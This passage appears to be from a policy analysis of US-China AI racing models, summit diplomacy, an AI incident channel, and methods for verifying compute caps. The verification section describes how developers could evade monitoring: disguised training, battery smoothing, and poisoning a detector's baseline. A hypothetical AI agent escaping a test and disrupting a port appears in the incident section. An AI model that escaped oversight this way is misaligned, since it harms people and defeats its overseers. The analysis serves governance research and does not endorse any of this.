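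Passing the threshold makes restraint possible, but restraint may still require a lot of trust. The post's model assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as losing, a government that sees an 11% risk of doom must be about 90% sure its rival will hold back. At a 20% risk, it needs to be only about 44% sure. A modest increase in the risk leaders perceive could therefore do as much as years of diplomacy. Leaders' views could also make restraint harder. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might value winning far more than the post assumes.

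### Why knowing more can make a race worse

In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a random amount of skill and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

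Success is worth 1 and disaster 0. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. For teams with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If two such teams compete and skill can range from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% |
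| Both teams' skill | 42% |

Teams that know nothing stay careful, because cutting safety would add a definite risk for a small and uncertain advantage. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety until the rival no longer finds competing worthwhile. It accepts a 70% chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 and can be completely safe with a lead of 1. Halving the enmity lowers the 42% to 23%. Extra competitors usually raise the risk, and five bitter rivals face a 60% chance of disaster even if they know nothing.

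This result is a better argument against publicising every lab's progress during a race than against inspections under a treaty, though it seems to count against the openness that most agreements need. The teams in the model cannot make an agreement, and learning that a rival has stopped is very different from learning that it is catching up. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their model cannot represent a government that fears extinction more than defeat, because it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success.

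### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. These are that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

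Like the supporters of MAIM, they think a rival would have good reason to attack such a project before it was finished. The United States might avoid an attack if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race. Secrecy might help, but a project of that size is hard to hide. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research that would let China keep up, but China might then turn to force.

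An AI system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that owns it. One country could probably gain so large an advantage only if AI improved very suddenly, before others caught up, and that would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Even if control worked, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. In the United States, they could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

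In an example from Katzke and Futerman, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the same calculation as before, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to hold back too.

The argument works well against people who want military dominance, but less well against a government that wants economic growth and thinks the danger is small. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case where fear would lead a state to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. The United States would then race, unless an agreement that inspectors could verify reduced the 20% to below 10%.

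Their prediction of war is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, but they think that could change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. They still oppose racing, because the United States might lose the race or lose control of the AI it built.

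### When one country is ahead

The United States and China are not equals, and the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for unequal rivals. In this model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, before each country would pause. The rivals in the table are bitter enemies, and the leader in the unequal case would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice.

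| | Equal countries | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival does | 1.6 | Any level | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If both countries thought a catastrophe was twice as bad as a win is good, the leader would pause and the follower would race. The follower is hard to persuade because a "pause" in this model only makes development safe, and one country, usually the leader, still reaches superintelligence.

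Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly recognise the danger. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by Biden that Trump later revoked. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The follower's reluctance reflects what political scientists call a concern about relative gains. A government may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival gains more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, May 2026), Mark Beall described a conversation he had in Beijing. He had pointed out that Washington and Moscow needed over ten years to start working together on nuclear risks, even after the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for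 the Soviet Union".

Compensation could make second place more bearable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal in which inspectors mostly watch the United States, because it has most of the chips. In return, China might get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic growth. That would be worth something, but China would still depend on the United States to keep its promise.

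The leader worries about how long it can safely stop. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. The follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas at first, but it slows as it gets closer because it has less to copy. If both countries pause but keep adding chips, a follower that then cheats would need 8.6 months to catch up after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two years. Under these assumptions, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

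Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The more useful result is that a pause gets weaker every month if both sides can keep building data centres. This result also shows why it is hard to reassure both countries at once. More chips would make China less afraid of being stuck in second place, but a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which would give the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

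### Threatening to throttle China

Simon Goldstein and Salib proposed a tougher bargain in October 2026. They expect Beijing to reject permanent second place, so they want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling", which it could then give up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. The most obvious tools for throttling are the controls on chips and the machines that make them.

Suppose throttling lowers China's payoff from racing by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the United States holds back, China then gets 2 from racing and 3 from holding back. If the United States races, China gets −1 from racing and 0 from holding back. China should therefore hold back whatever it expects the United States to do. But the threat of throttling doesn't change America's payoffs, so Beijing would need some other assurance that Washington would slow down too.

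The penalty must also depend on what China does. If Washington imposed it whether or not China raced, all of China's payoffs would fall by 2 and racing would still be China's best choice. The United States already restricts chip sales, so it would have to offer some relief from those restrictions or threaten something worse.

Beijing might not believe the threat. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). By the end of that year, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the administration was holding back new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting a trade truce. The chip rule of November 2026 suggests a firmer line. But Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published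 on 2 December, still describes American policy as caught between making deals and enforcing controls, with a middle path most likely.

China can also retaliate. The United States and China sharply increased their trade restrictions in 2025, then negotiated to roll them back. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, so seriously throttling China would probably hurt the United States as well. A trade war would also be a poor start to an agreement that depends on trust.

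Chinese self-reliance is a slower problem for the plan. In autumn 2025 China's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. When Trump offered better chips that December, *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argued that China didn't want them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls have made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain.

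Chinese developers would have little reason to use smuggled chips if they could manage without them, and Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, so the threat gives Washington real leverage today. That leverage will shrink as China builds its own supply, and making the threat would give Beijing another reason to build faster. If Washington wants to exchange throttling for pacing, it should probably do so soon.

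### What people in China say

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues suggest that it may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. But in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has also announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

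Some influential people in China seem worried about losing control of AI. The computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the IDAIS statement on red lines, and the developer Z.ai signed the later global call for them. Xi has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* admits that a layperson would find this hard to interpret. Chen Yixin's warning about Claude and GPT concerned hacking, which a government can fear without expecting AI to escape human control.

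Suspicion of American motives is easier to find. In September 2026 the state-run Global Times published Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the pacing debate wanted to contain China. They had some evidence for this, since Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had just said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, and Amodei's essay had promised that pacing need not mean giving up the American lead.

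Outsiders can't learn much from any of this about what Xi would do. State media choose which experts to quote, and officials often speak with foreign audiences in mind. Advisers may be franker in private, as Beall's counterpart perhaps was, but they don't make the decision. China's behaviour is ambiguous too, because a country short of chips would look much the same whether it had decided not to race or couldn't. Its behaviour would be more revealing if it had plenty of chips and still used most of them to run existing models in factories and hospitals.

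Chinese officials have a similar problem reading Washington, but its public signals are blunter. A commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An official in Beijing who took these statements literally would assume that Washington still sees a payoff of 4 for racing alone and put the chance of American restraint well below 50%.

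## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials report a further promise about military AI. These are all political commitments that either president could drop at any time, and none limits what an AI company may build.

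### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after agreeing to do so. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and reports that neither side's account of it included a substantive agreement.

The United States sent the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology to the Geneva talks, but the Chinese delegation was led by a foreign ministry department that deals with North America. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks stalled because political and technical officials lacked counterparts on the other side. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*,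 neither the Geneva channel nor the envoy's post survived the change of American president.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was brief and non-binding, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes, but until autumn 2026 it was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

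It was also an easy promise to make, because American policy already required a human in such decisions and few leaders would want to give up that power. The promise doesn't cover AI that only advises. If an early-warning system showed incoming missiles and a president had a few minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but it would depend almost entirely on the system being right. Even so, the two governments agreed on something specific six months after failing to agree on anything in Geneva.

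### The Beijing summit

Official talks then stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap "remarkable" given how fast AI was developing. The gap began to close when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

Both governments have announced a dialogue on AI, but China seemed in no hurry to publicize it. At first only the Americans reported the agreement. On the last day of the visit, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a long account of the results. As published in the foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi* (2026), it listed planned exchanges on trade, military relations, health, farming, tourism and policing, but did not mention AI. Four days later a ministry spokesman told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch the dialogue. This confirmed earlier remarks by Scott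 Bessent, the US treasury secretary (Malay Mail, 2026).

Neither side had settled who would take part. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai observed that trade negotiators were coordinating the AI talks because they already met often. They expected the talks to focus more on trade and therefore to cover export controls. Trade negotiators did run the next round, as the analysts expected, but the talks did not cover export controls.

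### The American proposal in New York

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of any AI incident serious enough to be a national security event, and described this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer kept controls on chips and chip-making machines out of the discussion, though they are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

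China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese account did not address the proposal. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also meant to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Such sharing would require much more of Chinese developers than an occasional message between officials would.

### The Washington summit

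Less than a week later, Beijing accepted the idea of a channel. Both governments published results after Xi met Trump on 24 and 25 September. The table compares the American version, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
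|---|---|---|
| Talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | An "AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents, still to be set up |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The list of outcomes has no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout |

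The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results, because both governments announced them in nearly the same words. Neither account describes a signed agreement on AI. The Chinese account mentions a document on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but the two sides had only agreed to sign it "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

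The agreement on terminology looks one-sided. When asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A month later, Wang Yi was still using the term "artificial intelligence".

The meaning of "super intelligence" would matter little in talks between the two governments, but it could cause real trouble in a treaty. Trump's use of the term would include a program that sorts email, while MIRI's draft treaty uses nearly the same word for a system that could destroy humanity. A joint promise not to build "super intelligence" would be either absurd or extremely important, depending on the definition used.

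The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 23 October Wang Yi called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026). Beijing sounds more willing to accept rules. But it risks little by asking for them while Washington refuses, and Wang did not say whether the rules would limit Chinese companies or open their data centres to inspection.

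### What would count as an incident

The channel could be useful in an emergency. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and began shutting down cranes at a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing would see what looked like an attack from American computers. A quick message from Washington might persuade them that it was an accident, and the agent's engineers might be able to help stop it. A Tsinghua University expert whose views appear in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

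Deciding when to send the message is the hard part. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each government would have to report. Bessent's original threshold, a national security event, is high. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July might well have fallen below it, since nobody was hurt and the company's staff stopped the attack. But other developers learn what can go wrong from near misses like that one. With a lower threshold, officials would learn more, but each report would also reveal weaknesses in American or Chinese systems to the other country.

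American officials could not have told anyone whose AI was responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion until OpenAI traced it to its own experiment. In a real crisis, the days lost to such a delay might be the most important ones. Beijing might also doubt an American claim that an attack was an accident, since a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same. Washington could offer records of what the agent had done, but these might reveal how an American company builds its models.

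Logogram's unofficial proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would make the channel voluntary and limit it to technical information about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and criminal misuse. It would exclude attacks clearly traced to a government. This exclusion is sensible, since neither side would report its own cyberattacks, but it helps less in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows who is behind it.

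Logogram's proposal would also have officials use the channel for routine exchanges between emergencies. This would require permanent staff who understand the technology, and it is unclear who they would be. Bessent has led the American side so far, but CAISI, the government's main team for testing frontier models, belongs to the Commerce Department. The Geneva talks showed that a channel can easily disappear when the people running it leave. A published agenda and list of participants for the November round would be better evidence of progress than another friendly statement from the presidents.

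The two governments have not announced what a country must do after it sends or receives an alert. It might have to shut the system down, share technical data or only answer. A country might not even answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call with China's defence minister.

### Shenzhen and the new chip rules

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

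In describing the promise, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

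The Chinese account of Xi's remarks is much more general. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026) says he called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. That is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is not a promise about military operations. The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement did, but rests on weaker evidence. It would also be very hard to check, because an outsider watching a missile launch cannot see whether a person or a program chose the target.

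In the same week, Washington made it harder for China to use American chips. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Monday 16 November, and they took effect on the 19th, the day the two presidents met. They cover the overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent chips they cannot buy. Bessent said afterwards that officials had "curtailed" remote access.

Chinese companies may still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but nothing more advanced. Bessent said they had ordered few while China tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". He argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

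Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its export controls anyway. Washington did tighten them, yet Xi went ahead with the meeting and still called for closer coordination on AI risks. This is some evidence for Amodei's view that the United States can cooperate with China on safety without relaxing export controls. But Xi had to give up almost nothing in Shenzhen, whereas a pacing deal would require him to slow Chinese companies while Washington restricted their chips.

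The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of their tariff truce. Binding limits on AI are very unlikely, given what American officials have said about global governance. A more realistic success would be a modest step, such as naming the officials who will run the alert channel or agreeing on a few examples of reportable incidents. If neither happens in Miami, the next G20 opportunity will come when Britain holds the presidency. Britain wants its Manchester Compact to cover incident reporting as well.

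### Scientists and voters

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants drew up red lines for AI, saying that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

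These red lines address the dangers of frontier AI much more directly than the nuclear promise that Biden and Xi made eight months later. The scientists could agree on them partly because they did not have to enforce them or answer to a military. The red lines gave researchers in both countries a common vocabulary, and the organisers of the later global call for red lines used similar examples. But neither government has adopted them, and it is hard to show that they influenced what the presidents said in Lima or Shenzhen.

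The essay in China Focus suggests using this work to have CAISI and its Chinese counterpart jointly define what counts as a system improving itself or attacking autonomously. Developers would then test each frontier model against those definitions before release. Technical staff could start on the definitions without a treaty, but agreeing to delay a model that failed the tests would be much harder.

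Some Chinese scholars share the fears of people who want a ban. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng, who told a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders that scientists had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. MIRI collects statements that support its case, and scholars don't decide Chinese policy, but the quotations are still evidence that fear of superintelligence isn't only American.

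Public concern about catastrophic risks was growing in the United States before the Washington summit, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's poll found majority support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe, but the question did not mention China. Voters who want companies to be careful might not support letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, or slowing down while they suspect Beijing of cheating. A president would first have to seek a treaty, but public concern about AI would then make it easier to find 67 senators to support it.

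### The distance to binding limits

These steps are small compared with the proposals for binding limits. The United States and China are near the start of even the gradual path that MIRI's team suggested. They have agreed to set up something like a hotline, but they skipped the promise about cyberattacks that was meant to come first, and they have not announced any plan to tell each other about training runs.

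Wagman's pact would also need more than an alert channel, because it depends on warnings before anything goes wrong, and incident reports would usually arrive afterwards. To give those warnings, each government would have to reveal sensitive facts about projects that were going well.

Many supporters of the talks do not want them to lead to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, and the Tsinghua expert calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes joint "aggressive action" very difficult.

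The Cold War offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones less than two months later. Each could detect the other's explosions from a distance, so neither had to let inspectors in. They took nine more years to agree on limits for long-range missiles, waiting until satellites could count the launchers.

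## Can compliance be checked?

Satellites eventually let the Cold War powers count each other's missile launchers. Training runs are harder to detect, and the difficulty depends on their size. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The table assumes that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

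| Training run | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 290 days | 0.14 megawatts |

Lower caps are harder to police. A company would need one of the world's larger data centres to break a 10^26 cap within a month. Breaking MIRI's cap of 10^24 in the same time would take about as much power as a large hospital uses.

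### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a site must be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

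In the best public test, Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their limit of about 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records help in a similar way. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cold stores. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check each one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other businesses that use as much power. Investigators would also need the local utility's help, and a government hiding a site could generate its own electricity.

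Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide. Since 100,000 chips can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month, satellites alone would not reassure a government that expected determined cheating.

### Keeping a register of chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Monitors could follow almost all new production because so few companies make advanced chips or the machines and memory needed for them.

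Chips could also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so someone who extracts the key can defeat the check by using it on another machine.

The register's main gap is the chips that companies sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the sites of only 15%. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Housing all of those in one place would take an enormous and conspicuous data centre, but about a thousand of them would be enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in a month.

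A chip register would be especially hard for China, because it would have to declare chips smuggled in against American law. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish the owners. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, provided the register covers the newer ones.

### Shavit's inspection system

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that much later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

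At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the piece of the model's weights in its memory and record a "hash" of it, which is a short fingerprint. Changing the data even slightly produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The timing has to be random, or a developer could load harmless weights just before each copy.

The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to exactly those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the two sides would test the transcript by a method that needs less, for instance repeating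 parts of the run. The transcript would then show how much compute the developer had used. Inspectors would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

Inspectors need to check only a few chips if the illegal run is large. Suppose the run used 1% of a company's chips, and 95% of those recorded a hash during the run. Each random inspection of a chip then has a 0.95% chance of finding evidence, and the chance of finding none in n inspections is (1 − 0.0095)^n. About 240 inspections give a 90% chance of catching the company. If the run used half the company's chips, four inspections would be enough.

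Shavit estimated that inspecting 232,000 chips a year, out of 10 million worldwide, would give a 90% chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP training run within a month. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would need roughly ten times as many inspectors. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed.

The system has some gaps. A skilled attacker with physical access to a chip can usually defeat its security, so inspectors would rely on finding physical damage afterwards. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Scientists also use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit offers no reliable way to tell this work apart from training, and would exempt some chips until someone finds one.

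Repeating a computation can also give slightly different numbers, so a cheat can blame a mismatch on this variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a way to reproduce a trained model's answers exactly, so that a check gives a pass or fail. The method applies to running models, not to training them.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends building six independent checks, because no single one is reliable enough. Three are technical: security features on chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. A cheat who fooled a power sensor would still have to keep every employee quiet.

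The table puts most of these beside the checks described above.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Usable now |
| Chip register | New chips that go astray | Chips sold earlier | Needs access to factories |
| On-site inspectors | Undeclared chips and tampering at known sites | Hidden sites | Usable now |
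| Security features on chips | What code a chip ran | Anything, if someone breaks the security | Needs years of work |
| Network taps | Data that doesn't match declared work | Work at sites without taps | Mostly designs |
| Power sensors | Undeclared kinds of work | Work that resembles declared work | Early tests |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of many kinds | Small, loyal teams | Usable now |

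Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. They also limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so even a complete set of layers might miss a 10^24 run on a few hundred chips.

### Tests with power sensors

The most encouraging experiments of 2026 used electrical measurements to detect AI training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved 98% accuracy with readings from the chips themselves, but their detection rate fell to 43% for one kind of disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp had similar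 trouble with that disguise until they added a test for each update to the model's weights, which raised detection to at least 98%.

Both teams had built their software to recognize training, so a developer could try a disguise that it wasn't built to recognize. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current that a chip draws during permitted work and had the software flag anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. However, the test used a small model on one chip and did not include an opponent who adapted to the detector.

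The weak point is the recording of "permitted" work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were making this recording, the detector could learn to ignore training. In one test, he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely but raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recording being made and regularly run hidden training of their own to check that the detector detects it.

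An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. An undeclared weather simulation would set it off too, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

#### One meter for a whole building

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors attach probes to individual chips. A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive. During large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls roughly once a second.

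Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated detecting AI training from a datacentre's power use. They caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method needs only two power readings a second. The most effective disguise they tried was to vary the amount of work between pauses. It let 13% of runs escape a full day of monitoring, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

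Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training. Some owners may install batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid, so a battery would not prove bad intent. Inspectors could put a meter on the battery too.

A meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could legitimately use between 100 and 150 units of energy. If the operator runs them efficiently and uses only 100 units, it can use the other 50 for secret work. If each secret operation needs only half a unit, the operator can hide another 100 operations.

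The same three researchers measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under known conditions and impose several other restrictions, the maximum hidden work fell to 5.9%. That would be a useful safeguard for a 10^26 cap, but 5.9% of a data centre with 100,000 chips could still complete a 10^24 run in under a week.

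### Devices that watch the chips

Closer monitoring would mean adding hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the chip. Opening the case would erase the keys that the chip uses to sign its reports, and might also destroy the chip. The second processor could also stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Because this would make it an off-switch, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such use.

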